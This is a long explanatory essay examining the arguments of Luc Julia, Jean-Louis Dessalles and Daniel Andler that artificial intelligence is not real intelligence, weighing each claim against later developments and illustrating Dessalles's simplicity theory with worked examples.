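# The French claim that artificial intelligence is not real intelligence

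## What do French authors mean when they say AI is not intelligent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter or spotting a tumour on a scan. The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In France, several well-known authors have argued that AI is not intelligent at all, or not in the way people are. The main books, by an engineer, a computer scientist and a philosopher, have similar titles but make quite different arguments.

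The engineer is Luc Julia, whom the press usually presents as a co-creator of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. According to the news site ActuIA, he was vice-president of innovation at Samsung when he published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("artificial intelligence does not exist") in 2019 with the novelist Ondine Khayat. Julia (2025) reused the sentence as the subtitle of *IA génératives, pas créatives*, adding the word "still". An English book, *The AI Illusion*, followed in 2026. El Khoury (2026), in *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion*, calls it a sceptical take on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request.

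Jean-Louis Dessalles is a computer scientist at the engineering school Télécom Paris. According to the school, he himself uses AI to model what makes a remark relevant in spontaneous conversation. His book *Des intelligences TRÈS artificielles* ("Very artificial intelligences") also came out in 2019. Ghiskier and Moulai (2020), in a review of the same title, highlight his phrase "zombie AI", which describes a machine that carries out intelligent tasks by reflex and knows nothing.

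The philosopher Daniel Andler is an emeritus professor at Sorbonne Université. He started out as a mathematician, with a Berkeley doctorate in logic, and moved in the 1980s towards philosophy and cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, neuroscientists and others, according to his *Academic CV* (2025). He signed the introduction to his book *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* (2023) in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. He and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi have since discussed the newer systems in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025).

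### The machines in question

Until the 1980s most AI was symbolic. Programmers wrote explicit rules, and the program applied them to symbols. Andler and Khamassi explain that this method was based on a picture of human thinking as a sort of logic that works on sentences in an inner language. A typical product was the expert system, which chains together a specialist's if-then rules. The English edition of Julia's book, *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives a simple example in which a program needs only a rule or two to tell dogs from snakes, since it can count the paws and check for scales.

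A neural network does the same job without anyone writing the rule. It multiplies each input (paws, scales) by a number called a weight, combines the results, and outputs a probability for "dog" and another for "snake". The initial weights give poor answers, so a training algorithm goes through examples labeled with the right answers and adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 learned in roughly this way, with a few dozen artificial neurons. In Julia and Khayat's example, the trained network is then given a crocodile, which has both paws and scales but belongs to neither class, and it assigns each class a probability close to 50%.

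Neural networks stayed on the margins of AI research for decades. Their theory matured in the mid-1980s, but they came to dominate the field only later, when the internet provided enough examples and graphics chips enough computing power to train networks with many layers. Training such networks is called "deep learning", and nearly every AI system now in the news depends on it.

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. People then steer a second phase of training, which rewards it for useful answers. Andler and Khamassi add two points that matter for all the deflationary arguments. Memorised texts fall far short of explaining what an LLM can do, and nobody, including the people who build it, can fully explain how it does it. LLMs also now do more than produce text. In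 *L’IA rend fou*, a July 2026 debate between two French mathematicians in the magazine Regards, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien described "agentic" versions that launch tasks on a computer, change files and operate other software.

Reasoning models are LLMs with extra training or extra components. Before answering, they write out intermediate steps, break the problem into smaller ones, and often check and correct the result. The principles behind them date from 2022, so Julia and Dessalles wrote their 2019 books before such models existed. They had in mind machines that sorted photographs or played Go. When somebody repeats their claims today, it helps to ask which kind of machine is meant.

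The last term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a goal and has no agreed definition. Early researchers wanted one program that could solve problems of every sort; Allen Newell and Herbert Simon even called theirs the General Problem Solver. Most of the field then retreated to building one program per task. A few researchers revived the old goal around the end of the 1990s, and LLMs made it respectable. Andler and Khamassi find three different things under the label:

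- a system that can do any task that consists in handling information, lies within human reach, can be put and answered in ordinary language, and has a result one can score;
- a system that can do everything human intelligence can do;
- a system whose intelligence is *like* ours, a synthetic version of the same thing.

Each version requires more than the one before it. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers, argued that AGI was already here, but they meant the weakest version. A philosopher who denies that machines will ever have a mind like ours means the strongest. The two sides can therefore seem to contradict each other without actually disagreeing. Andler and Khamassi also warn that none of the three versions is entirely clear, because they all depend on a notion of human intelligence that nobody has defined precisely.

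### What is it that does not exist?

The phrase "artificial intelligence" is also ambiguous. In a footnote, Andler and Khamassi distinguish three uses. It can refer to a property, the intelligence that engineers hope to give a machine; to the research programme that pursues this property, along with the companies and institutes behind it; or to the resulting systems, as when someone says that "an AI" wrote the report.

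Taken literally, Julia's sentence "AI does not exist" is debatable only if "AI" means the property of intelligence. It then means either that no machine has intelligence yet or that no machine could have it, and the evidence for these two claims would be quite different. If "AI" means the research programme, the sentence is false and nobody can seriously mean it, since the programme has existed since the 1950s and now receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If "AI" means the systems, the sentence is also literally false, since anyone with a phone can use one. Someone who says it of ChatGPT must mean something else, probably that ChatGPT does not deserve to be called intelligent.

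Julia switches between these uses. He and Khayat write that trained networks only parrot what people have taught them, which is a claim about the systems and the property they lack. Shortly afterwards they call AI a term for "a discipline that has nothing to do with intelligence", which is a claim about the research programme. They do not object to the systems themselves. They write about the technology with some enthusiasm and would like the initials to stand for "augmented intelligence". On the most charitable reading, they mean that the thinking machine of the cinema does not exist. ActuIA summed up the book as a contrast between "Hollywood's" AI and the real kind.

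Dessalles uses the plural "intelligences" in his title, so he accepts that the systems exist and even calls them intelligences, but he denies that current ones have much intelligence. He also writes about what a true artificial intelligence would be, as something one might build. Andler denies that a machine could have human intelligence at all.

Andler also worries about a looser usage, in which even the simplest app or connected gadget counts as "AI". Some people think the term is now so confusing that everyone should drop it. Andler would keep it, partly because it is too widely used to abandon. He would distinguish a strict sense, which covers a particular intellectual tradition and what it has built, from a broad sense that covers anything that improves the digital world.

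AI can be defined without taking a side in this debate. Cédric Villani, the mathematician who led a 2018 report on AI for the French president, recalled in Regards that he had begun by asking for a definition, as a mathematician would, and soon found that there was no good one. The best he could do was what he called a pseudo-definition, that AI is "any electronic technique that automates a task one would have thought reserved for humans". He acknowledged that this leaves unclear who "one" is and what "would have thought" means. By 2026 he had added, half-jokingly, that the technique must also attract buzz. People may call a technique AI in one period and stop doing so in the next.

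Villani defines AI by a technique, a task and somebody's expectations, so a system can meet his definition whether or not anything in it understands or thinks. By this standard AI obviously exists. Later in the same conversation, Villani objected to the word "think" and said that a program wants nothing and is only a formula. His definition doesn't depend on that view, so someone who believes that LLMs do think could use it unchanged.

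The Villani mission's *What is artificial intelligence* (2018) also describes AI as "more of an ambition", that of understanding human cognition by building processes that emulate it. This again treats AI as a research programme, but includes the human mind in the description. Both ideas go back to the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which Julia and Khayat quote at length. Its organisers wanted to simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" and to have machines solve "the kinds of problems now reserved for humans". A machine could solve many of these problems without anyone agreeing that it had simulated intelligence.

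### Four claims under one slogan

"AI is not intelligent" can express at least four claims. They concern a word, a mental operation that AI lacks, what kind of thing intelligence is, and the future. Each needs different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

Julia's main claim is that the name is wrong. He and Khayat call it a sham, arguing that the founders named the field after what they wished computers could do rather than what computers could do. Evidence that the word misleads people, for instance that users trust a system more because it is called intelligent, would support him, while evidence that people use the word without being fooled would count against him. Physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they learned to split one, and this did no harm. The Dartmouth organisers hoped for machines that use language, form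 abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. Julia's complaint could become outdated as machines do more of these things, because the name would then rest less on a wish.

Dessalles makes a claim about mechanism, and it is the easiest of the four to test. Dessalles's May 2019 talk, *Contrasting artificial intelligence with human intelligence*, attributed the gap mainly to "a small set of cognitive operations, such as contrast or simplicity detection", which people perform on the spot. Two years later, Dessalles's *Is there intelligence in artificial intelligence?* gave examples of what neural networks could not do: continue the sequence 1223334444 (with five 5s), work out that an animal dead on Tuesday will not be alive on Wednesday, or notice that a face has no nose.

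If networks kept failing at such things however much data they received, that would be good evidence for Dessalles. Success would be evidence against him, but the examples would have to be new, because a puzzle he has published may now be in the training text, and a network could solve it almost by rote. His claim is also limited to networks that do all their learning in advance and only match when used. If a reasoning model solved the sequence step by step, one could say either that Dessalles was wrong or that engineers had added the kind of operation he said was missing. Right answers alone would not settle which, so somebody would have to look at how the model reached them.

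Test results have almost no bearing on Andler's claim that intelligence in the human sense is a norm by which we judge how someone deals with their world, and that only a human being can have it. He accepts that AI solves more and more problems, so another solved problem is no objection. An opponent has to dispute his account of intelligence. One way is to argue that intelligence is the ability to solve problems, which Andler says is how most psychologists understand it. Another is to accept that it is a norm and ask why the norm could not apply to a machine that acts in the world. Andler's case would be stronger with a convincing example of someone, or something, that solves every problem set before it but that we would still hesitate to call intelligent. Whether or not he is right, his claim gives very little guidance about what machines will be able to do.

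The remaining claim is a forecast that AI will never do some particular task. Julia has made at least one such forecast. The headline of an item for French public radio by Colombain (2019), *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais*, quotes Julia as saying that the self-driving car will never exist. One clear counterexample would refute a forecast like this, but no number of years without one can prove it. Whether it has been refuted depends on what counts as a counterexample. A car that needs no driver on the mapped streets of one city may or may not be the car Julia meant. Unless forecasters specify this beforehand, they can always say they meant a harder version of the task.

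Optimists have also made predictions about AI that failed. Dessalles opens his book with such predictions, and Ghiskier and Moulai cite one of them, Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would do any task a person can. Dessalles himself is more careful, writing in the 2021 article that it was impossible to know what the successors of GPT-3, then the best-known language model, might do in five, ten or twenty years. Andler and Khamassi think that AI far stronger than today's could arrive within years or decades, though Andler thinks it would still not be intelligent in the human sense.

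## Why does Luc Julia say that artificial intelligence does not exist?

Julia sets out his case in a chapter of the 2019 book called "The Misnomer". The chapter starts at Dartmouth and wanders through a chess computer, a quiz-show computer, a racist chatbot and Tesla's driving aid, and the premises lie scattered among the anecdotes. Put in order, the argument of Julia and Khayat is roughly this:

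1. In 1956 the founders of the field named it after what they hoped computers would do. Computers could not do it then, and the workshop did not discover how to simulate intelligence.
2. The programs people have built since then only give back what people put into them, as rules or as examples, and each program works in a single domain.
3. Brains work differently. A brain has about a hundred billion neurons, while the perceptron had tens. People also need far fewer examples than machines do, and they understand context.
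4. So the programs have no intelligence, and the name is false.
5. The false name encourages wild promises and wild fears, and these could bring research to a halt.
6. The initials should therefore stand for "augmented intelligence", meaning tools that make intelligent people more capable.

Steps 5 and 6 are practical advice that a hospital could take without believing step 4, for instance to remind its doctors that the diagnosis is still theirs. The claim that AI does not exist has to come from the first three steps.

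### What the name can prove

According to the Icelandic sagas, Erik the Red chose the name Greenland because a pleasant name would attract settlers. His motive is a reason to doubt the name, but we know that most of the island is under ice because people went and looked. Step 1 has the same limit. If the Dartmouth organisers named their field after something they hoped to achieve, that is a reason to check whether it has been achieved, which has to be done in steps 2 and 3.

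Accounts of how the field got its name also differ. The book attributes the name to the founders' wishful thinking. Colombain, presenting the book on public radio in January 2019, said that computing research needed money, and that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky presented their work as artificial intelligence to win support. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since people seeking funding often describe what they hope to achieve.

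A third version of Julia's argument conflicts with the Dartmouth proposal and with the complaint that "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer. According to a listener's notes on a talk of 9 December 2025, Julia (2025) said in *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* that the word "intelligence" is ambiguous and means information in "AI". He reasoned that people build statistical models from data, and data is information, so there is nothing intelligent about AI. But the Dartmouth proposal is about learning, language and abstraction, which is intelligence in the ordinary sense. And if the founders had only meant information, their name would have been accurate, because computers do process information and artificial intelligence in that sense would exist.

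### The crocodile

Julia and Khayat's classifier, trained on dogs and snakes, is meant to show that a network only parrots its lessons. It helps to put numbers on it. Suppose training has settled on a score of one point per paw, minus four points for scales, and a standard formula turns the score *s* into a probability of "dog":

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A dog scores 4, which gives 98%. A snake scores −4, which gives 2%. A crocodile scores 4 − 4 = 0, which gives exactly 50%. A dog that has lost a leg scores 3, which still gives 95%, whereas a rule requiring four paws would reject it. Julia and Khayat themselves mention this tolerance of ambiguity as the advantage of networks over hand-written rules.

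However, a network trained on the same examples need not put the crocodile at 50%. If each paw counts for two points instead of one, the network sorts ordinary dogs and snakes just as well, but the crocodile scores 4 and is classified as a dog at 98%. No animal in the training set had both paws and scales, so the examples don't show which should matter more. This result is worse than the book's 50%, which at least looks like doubt.

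So the example does show a real weakness, though I'd locate it differently from the word "parroting".

The person who built the classifier gave it only two possible answers, dog and snake. A zoologist limited to those answers could not label any other animal correctly either, but could point out that the question was flawed, which the classifier has no means of doing.

An LLM does not have this particular defect, because it has no fixed list of answers. Asked for an animal with four paws and scales, it will list crocodiles, lizards and perhaps a pangolin. Julia could fairly reply that its training text often mentions crocodiles, so it is still repeating what people taught it, only on a larger scale. The example therefore no longer settles whether AI only repeats what it was taught. The parrot theory needs to be tested on answers that were in nobody's text, such as the proofs of open mathematical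 problems that AI systems have since found.

### A hundred thousand cats

Julia and Khayat write that a machine needs something like 100,000 pictures to recognise a cat with 95% accuracy. Citing unnamed psychologists, they say a child needs only two and then recognises cats for life in nearly any circumstances. They take this difference as proof that brains use very different methods from computer programs.

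The comparison is uneven because the machine in the example starts from nothing, while a child who meets a second cat has already spent thousands of hours looking at things with a visual system shaped by evolution. A network already trained on millions of varied pictures can often learn to recognize a new kind of object from a handful of examples, and an LLM can usually use an invented word correctly after seeing it in one or two sentences. The figure of 100,000 is therefore out of date as an estimate of how many examples a machine needs to learn one more category.

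The claim has held up much better when applied to total experience. In the December 2025 talk, Julia gave rough amounts of data for each generation of systems: 100,000 to a million items for early machine learning, 10 to 100 million for deep learning, and a billion to a trillion for generative AI. No child hears a trillion words, and by these figures the gap between machines and children has widened since 2019. Anyone who thinks that networks learn just as people do needs to explain that gap.

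But a machine that needs many examples still learns. Its inefficiency would show that it has no intelligence only if intelligence were defined by how little experience a learner needs. That definition is possible, and the cat example would then count directly against machines, but Julia and Khayat do not propose it in the chapter.

Julia and Khayat also argue that if nobody has shown the machine a cat at night, there is "almost no chance" that it will recognise one. They say more data can't fully solve this, because nobody can anticipate every circumstance and the computers would eventually run out of memory and power. Going by the ranges Julia gave later, developers went on to use between a hundred and ten thousand times more data. He and Khayat gave no date for when computers would reach their limit, but that limit was clearly much higher than their readers in 2019 would have guessed.

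### Unlike a brain, and therefore not intelligent?

Even if step 3 is true and networks work nothing like brains, that alone doesn't show that they lack intelligence. Pascal's calculating machine of 1642, which Julia calls the first AI, added numbers with gears. Brains don't add that way, but the machine still added, because only the result matters for addition. Intelligence may also depend on how the result is produced, and some philosophers think it does, but someone who relies on step 3 has to argue for this.

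Julia and Khayat also concede that "we don't even know today how the brain works exactly", which weakens their premise. They can point to differences, but without knowing what makes a brain intelligent, they can't tell whether those differences matter. The number of neurons seems an especially poor candidate, because engineers can add more.

They also describe how famous machines work and conclude that no intelligence was involved. They write that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by memory and brute force, without thinking. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could go through 500 gigabytes of data per second, so they call its performance "nothing more than knowledge processing". They may well be right about Deep Blue. But if a describable mechanism is enough to disqualify a system, then people would no longer count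 as intelligent once neuroscientists could fully explain how the brain works.

AlphaGo is the most difficult case for Julia and Khayat. The program, built by the British company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. They explain that Go has far too many possible positions for brute force, so DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 30 million moves from 160,000 games and then let two copies play each other to improve. It won, they write, with "methods and strategies that were not at all human". A few pages later they say of all their examples, including AlphaGo, that "they don't invent anything new". These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a program can't copy a strategy that was absent from the human games it learned from.

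One could still defend step 2 by saying that people chose the game, wrote down the rules and decided that winning was the goal. Julia and Khayat lean towards this defence when they write that the machines are no more than what human programmers have decided they should be. This is a reasonable point about who sets the goals, but it is much weaker than the claim that the machine only repeats what it was taught.

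They also insist that programmers know "perfectly well" how their systems work. As evidence, they cite a method for loan decisions. If the software refuses a loan, one can compute the smallest change in income or debt that would have led it to accept. This is useful to the applicant, but it does not describe what happens inside the network, which Andler and Khamassi say nobody can fully explain in the case of LLMs.

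### A box of specialised tools

In his talks Julia often argues by analogy instead. In December 2025 he said that AI is a toolbox, and that it is natural for tools to be better than we are at what they're for. A hammer drives nails better than a fist does, but we still decide what to hammer. In an undated interview about cars, Politique Internationale's *AI in service of mobility*, he called AI "a set of tools" with nothing magical about it.

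Newspapers used to treat each victory over a champion as a sign that machines had become intelligent. The hammer comparison works well against this common mistake, because it shows that being better than people at something is not enough. But it doesn't show that a tool can't be intelligent, since intelligence doesn't require being the one who decides. An interpreter at a summit decides nothing about what the presidents say to each other, and we would still call the work intelligent.

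The toolbox comparison also fitted the machines of 2019 better than it fits an LLM. Deep Blue and AlphaGo could each play only one game, so it was accurate to describe them as separate tools for separate jobs. A single LLM can translate a contract, debug a program and explain a joke. The second half of step 2, that each program works in a single domain, is therefore false for LLMs, and conclusions that depend on it no longer follow.

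According to the notes, Julia acknowledged the change, telling his audience that the prompt, the request a user types in, makes it possible to ask for anything. But he said that systems which do everything make a huge number of errors. He put ChatGPT's error rate in September at 40%, and said that specialised systems restricted to trusted data could be right 99% of the time. The notes do not include the questions behind either figure, and an error rate means very little without them, because a test of obscure dates will produce a very different rate from a test of spelling.

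Whatever the right numbers are, this argument differs from the one in the 2019 book. The book said that the machine could not leave its domain, while the new argument is that it does so but works unreliably. Unreliability is a matter of degree, and engineers can reduce it. Julia also said that errors were multiplying because AI systems now learn from text that other AI systems wrote. So far the opposite has happened, and the leading models of 2026 are considerably more capable than those of 2025.

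### The car that will never exist

The name "augmented intelligence" has had some success. Renault, where Julia was chief scientific officer, uses it for its approach in Renault Group's *When AI boosts team efficiency and creativity*. Renault Group's *The “augmented car”, or how AI is redefining mobility* compares the AI in the cabin to a co-pilot. Julia's example in the Politique Internationale interview is a voice that encourages a speeding driver to brake. The name suits such cases because there is a driver to augment, but it is much less clear whose intelligence a driverless taxi augments.

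That makes the forecast in Colombain's headline, that the self-driving car will never exist, a good test. The book Julia was promoting is quite favourable to such cars, though. He and Khayat write that "we are not quite there yet", but that the cars will end up causing far fewer accidents than people do, and that Julia would sooner trust his children to an autonomous car than let them drive themselves. They also say that a car lacks the intelligence to react to situations nobody programmed, and that there will always be some. They cite the fatal Uber crash, in which, on their account, the system failed to classify a cyclist as one because a cyclist was too improbable at that place and time.

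The two statements are compatible if "the self-driving car" means a car that can go anywhere. Engineers grade driving automation in levels from 1 to 5. Julia and Khayat put the Teslas of the time at level 2, where the driver has to keep watching. At level 4 the car needs no driver within a set area or set conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. Newman reports in *Waymo CEO says true autonomous cars will never exist* that in November 2018 John Krafcik, then head of Google's sister company Waymo, said level 5 would never exist because "autonomy will always have constraints". So if Julia meant level 5, he was making the same claim that the head of the field's leading company had made two months earlier.

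On this reading, the forecast still holds. Driverless taxis work in areas that their operators have chosen and mapped, which makes them level 4. The forecast is also very unlikely to be wrong, because a car that drives in all conditions would have to handle a blizzard in which sensible people wouldn't drive.

Radio listeners who heard Julia say that the self-driving car would never exist probably took him to mean simply that no car would carry passengers around town without a driver. In that sense, his prediction failed fairly quickly. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. Europe is well behind, but the French policy body HCSP (2026) wrote in a May paper on autonomous cars that commercial service had begun in a few European cities, all of it on Chinese or American technology. Renault itself was testing a driverless bus in Barcelona with the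 firm WeRide, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune carried in March 2025.

The reason Julia and Khayat gave for the limit has also held up less well than the limit itself. They were right that no programmer can list every situation, but a car does not have to handle them all to be useful or safe, as they acknowledge when they predict fewer accidents. Their argument supports the conclusion that driverless cars will sometimes fail in ways a person would not, which is much more modest than the headline.

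### The third winter

An "AI winter" is a period in which interest in the field and funding for it decline. Julia and Khayat count two. The first came in the early 1970s, after a decade of failures in language and translation, and the second in the late 1980s, after personal computers and a large Japanese government project had raised hopes again. In 2019 they feared a third was coming. They blamed both the alarmists who predict that robots will take over and the enthusiasts who think AI will solve everything, and said that both groups were talking nonsense and damaging the field.

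No winter came, and investment kept growing. In his 2025 talk, Julia described the arrival of ChatGPT as the fastest adoption of any technology in history, with 100 million users in two months. But he and Khayat had described a winter only as a risk and had given no date. They also wrote that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term, and they compared AI's eventual importance to that of electricity. A reader who remembered only the title of their book would have missed this and been badly prepared for the following years.

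A collapse could still happen. Nicolas Rougier, a researcher in Bordeaux, wrote in The Conversation that returns on the colossal investment were slow to appear and that many experts feared a financial bubble. But a burst bubble would be evidence about prices, not about whether the technology works. The internet kept working after internet companies crashed in 2000. A crash would support Julia and Khayat's explanation only if it came from disappointment with exaggerated promises, and expensive electricity or a general recession could also cause one.

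### After ChatGPT

Julia published *IA génératives, pas créatives* in May 2025. The English book, published in 2026 under a similar title, has as its main thesis that generative AI systems recombine existing material and create nothing. El Khoury summarises the reasoning by saying that the program finds statistical patterns in a large body of human text and images and recombines them in response to a prompt.

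This is a more flexible version of the 2019 parrot comparison, and whether it is right depends largely on what "recombine" means. In a broad sense, people only recombine too, since every melody recombines a small set of notes and every proof recombines known rules of inference. In a narrow sense, recombining means producing something close to an existing work. Julia has evidence for that in some cases, and in his talk he pointed to lawsuits such as those by the New York Times against OpenAI and by Getty Images against Stability AI. But many outputs resemble no particular source, so they are recombinations only in the broad sense, which doesn't distinguish them from human work.

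Julia's other argument is that the human creates, through the prompt, while the machine only generates. According to the notes, he illustrated this with the Mona Lisa. The example doesn't support his argument well, because the sitter's husband, a Florentine merchant, probably commissioned the painting, and nobody credits him with creating it. Someone who spends a week refining prompts and discarding results may well be the author of the picture, but someone who just types "write me a poem" is commissioning work rather than creating it.

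Julia also explains hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make with full confidence. As El Khoury reports it, training takes points away for "I don't know", so the model produces something plausible, because it "lacks an internal mechanism to distinguish true from false statements". This combines two explanations, the scoring and a missing mechanism. A student who guesses in a multiple-choice exam because a blank scores zero may know that it's a guess. Likewise, if the scoring is to blame, developers can change it, and we learn little from hallucinations about what the model can distinguish. If the mechanism is missing, changing the scoring wouldn't help much. Julia's larger thesis depends on the missing mechanism, and the point about scoring doesn't show that it is missing.

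Some of the complaints Julia added after 2022 are not about intelligence. El Khoury was struck by Julia's pages on the electricity that large models use, and the December talk also covered cooling water and copyright. These complaints may be justified even if the models are highly intelligent. They explain his advice to build smaller, specialised systems. Delano's *There’s no point in developing these big ‘things’ like OpenAI* (2025), an interview published in Luxembourg before a conference, has that advice as its title.

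Julia seems to have softened his view of Deep Blue. In 2019 he and Khayat wrote that there was "no intelligence" in it, but the notes from December 2025 describe it as a machine that is intelligent only in a specific domain. The wording may be the listener's. If it is Julia's, he no longer means his slogan literally, because a machine that is intelligent at chess is an artificial intelligence, however limited. He is still campaigning, though. On 11 November 2026 the French site AgoraVox posted a video interview titled *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* ("Elon Musk has been lying since 2014").

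The more important change is that the claim is now limited to current methods. The chapter on the misnomer said without qualification that there is no such thing as artificial intelligence. The publisher's description of Julia's *The AI Illusion* (2026) instead calls AGI "scientifically impossible with current approaches", and a bookseller's text for the book limits the verdict to AI "as it is constructed now". In El Khoury's summary, more data and computing power will only give us bigger and better pattern finders.

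This is easier to defend but harder to check, because it depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models, for instance, could be seen as a refinement of the first ChatGPT or as a new approach. If a successor to these models did everything Julia calls impossible, he could say that the approach had changed, and his critics could disagree. He does expect one new kind of system, which would combine today's statistical methods with the logical methods of expert systems. The notes do not explain what the logical methods would add.

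## What does Jean-Louis Dessalles say neural networks lack?

Unlike Julia, who objects mostly to a name, Dessalles objects to how the machines work, and he has a theory of what to add to them. In 2021 he called a neural network "nothing more than a matching machine". It pairs an input with an output, such as a picture with the word "horse". The pairing is continuous, meaning a small change in the input nearly always causes only a small change in the output, so a network still outputs "horse" for a blurred photograph or for a horse that was in none of its training pictures. Dessalles first compares this to learning by heart, then changes the description to "almost-by heart" because the network also fills the gaps between its examples.

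Dessalles sees value in this ability. Doctors, pilots and Go players often work the same way when they decide by instinct. It also suits a bank, whose estimate of whether a customer will repay should change gradually with income. It suits a detective much less, because two very similar crime scenes may lead to completely different suspects, as Dessalles (2019) points out in *From Reflex to Reflection*. In his book of the same year, which Ghiskier and Moulai quote, he observes that nobody supposes a planet knows what an ellipse is just because it traces one.

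The English article lists ten limitations of deep learning, some of them overlapping. Together with the 2021 article and his work on conversation, it gives roughly this list of things people do and, according to Dessalles, networks don't:

- find the structure in something new, such as an unfamiliar number sequence;
- spot an exception nobody told them to look for, and name it;
- deny something and give the reason ("this is not a cat, it is too big");
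- learn a relation such as "prevent" or "chase" from one or two cases, and apply it systematically;
- reason over time, as with the animal that was dead on Tuesday;
- judge what is relevant;
- argue.

### The next number

Dessalles thought a purely statistical system might continue 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 with 4, 4, 3, 4, because the sample consists mainly of 4s with some 3s. Most people answer 5. In the slides of his May 2019 talk, Dessalles showed that a catalogue of sequences had 46 matches for these ten numbers, including one in which the next number is a fifth 4. The ten numbers therefore don't rule out 4, but 5 is the better answer because the rule behind it, "n repeated n times", is shorter.

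He treats a letter puzzle by the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in the same way. If abc becomes abd, what does ppqqrr become? Most people say ppqqss. They see abc as three successive letters and ppqqrr as the same pattern with every letter doubled, so one rule, "move the last item forward", covers both changes. The answer ppqqrs requires treating the last r separately from the other r, which makes the description longer.

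The measure behind this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Dessalles quotes one of its inventors, Gregory Chaitin: "Comprehension is compression." Neural networks do compress in this sense. A classifier with 1,000 possible labels saves log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, for every picture it labels correctly, because nobody has to supply the label. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Dessalles objects that this compression is only statistical. It relies on regularities across many past examples, so it misses a structure that appears for the first time.

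Dessalles gives an example of how little structure the older networks needed. If the pixels in a set of face photographs were shuffled in the same way for every picture, a person would see only noise, but a traditional network would learn to tell the faces apart just as well as from the originals. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are a partial exception because they process neighbouring pixels together.

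### The missing eyebrow

People who see a face with one eyebrow erased notice that something is wrong and know what it is. Dessalles explains this with an operation he calls contrast, in which the mind subtracts the closest typical case from what it sees and keeps only the large differences.

An example with invented numbers shows why discarding small differences matters. Suppose a program describes faces by 10,000 measurements and expresses each difference from the typical face in standard deviations, a measure of how much faces normally vary. One photograph is grainy, so every measurement is off by 0.1, and its squared distance from the typical face is 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. Another photograph is sharp but the face lacks an eyebrow, which puts four measurements off by 5 each, so its squared distance is 4 × 5² = 100. A system that uses only overall distance can't distinguish the two. If it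 first discards every difference below 2, no differences remain for the grainy photograph, and four remain for the other, all where the eyebrow should be.

What remains is itself a sort of image, so the network could classify it in turn and output "eyebrow". Dessalles wants to use the same method to produce explanations. If the only large difference between an animal and the typical cat is size, the explanation is "not a cat, too big". Contrast also handles words like "small", which have no fixed meaning. A small galaxy is larger than any bacterium but small compared with a typical galaxy. In a later set of slides, headed Télécom Paris, Dessalles adds that "to the right of" covers a very different distance when the landmark is a lamp than when it is the Eiffel Tower. Nobody could store all these meanings in advance, so he concludes that intelligent behaviour has to be worked out partly on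 the fly.

In 2019 he was frank that contrast and its companion, complexity drop, existed "mostly on paper".

### What is worth mentioning

Complexity drop is a concept from simplicity theory, which Dessalles has developed since the 2000s to explain why people find some events interesting and ignore others. Claude Shannon's standard measure of information doesn't explain this. By that measure, the static on an untuned television is as informative as a picture can be, yet people don't find it interesting.

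Dessalles (2008) proposed instead that people react to things that are simpler to describe than to produce. The size of the gap is the unexpectedness:

U = C_w − C_d

C_w is the length in bits of the shortest account of how the world produced the situation. C_d is the length in bits of the shortest description that distinguishes the situation from all others. In hindsight, people feel that the event had a probability of 2^(−U).

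A lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible combinations. The machine produces each of them equally easily, so C_w is log₂(13,983,816), or about 23.7 bits, for every draw. Only the length of the description varies. The table's figures of 6 bits for "one to six" and 11 bits for "start at 1 and go up in threes" are assumed.

| Draw | C_w | C_d | U | 2^(−U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
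| 5, 13, 22, 31, 38, 47 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | 23.7 | 11 | 12.7 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 23.7 | 6 | 17.7 | about 1 in 218,000 |

The ordinary lottery draw can't be described more briefly than by listing its numbers, so nothing about it seems odd. The draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is just as likely, but it would make the news because its description is so short. Saillenfest, Dessalles and Auber (2016), in *Role of Simplicity in Creative Behaviour*, use rougher figures, about 20 bits for the ordinary draw and at most 3 for the consecutive one, and get nearly the same gap.

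The last column shows how improbable a draw seems once it has happened, which is what Dessalles's formula measures. An ordinary draw gets a value near 1 because nobody is surprised when it comes up. These values cannot be probabilities in the textbook sense, since there are millions of ordinary draws and the probabilities of all possible draws should add up to 1. Dessalles accepts this.

The same subtraction applies to much small talk. The website Simplicity Theory gives the example of a child in a car who sees the mileage counter reach 66666 and has to tell the driver. Producing five digits takes five choices out of ten, or 16.6 bits, while describing these five takes one choice and a repetition, about 3.3 bits. The difference, U, is 13.3 bits, which corresponds to a probability of one in 10,000. Running into your sister at a distant airport is worth telling because the place is complicated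 to specify and your sister is simple to specify. A stranger at the same airport takes so many bits to single out that the difference disappears.

Distance works similarly. Dessalles has the complexity of a location grow as twice the logarithm of how far away it is, so every tenfold increase costs about 6.6 bits, and a burglary has to be more remarkable the further away it happens. A landmark shortens the description, which is why a fire at a famous cathedral is big news everywhere. (He submitted the revised article two weeks after the fire at Notre-Dame.)

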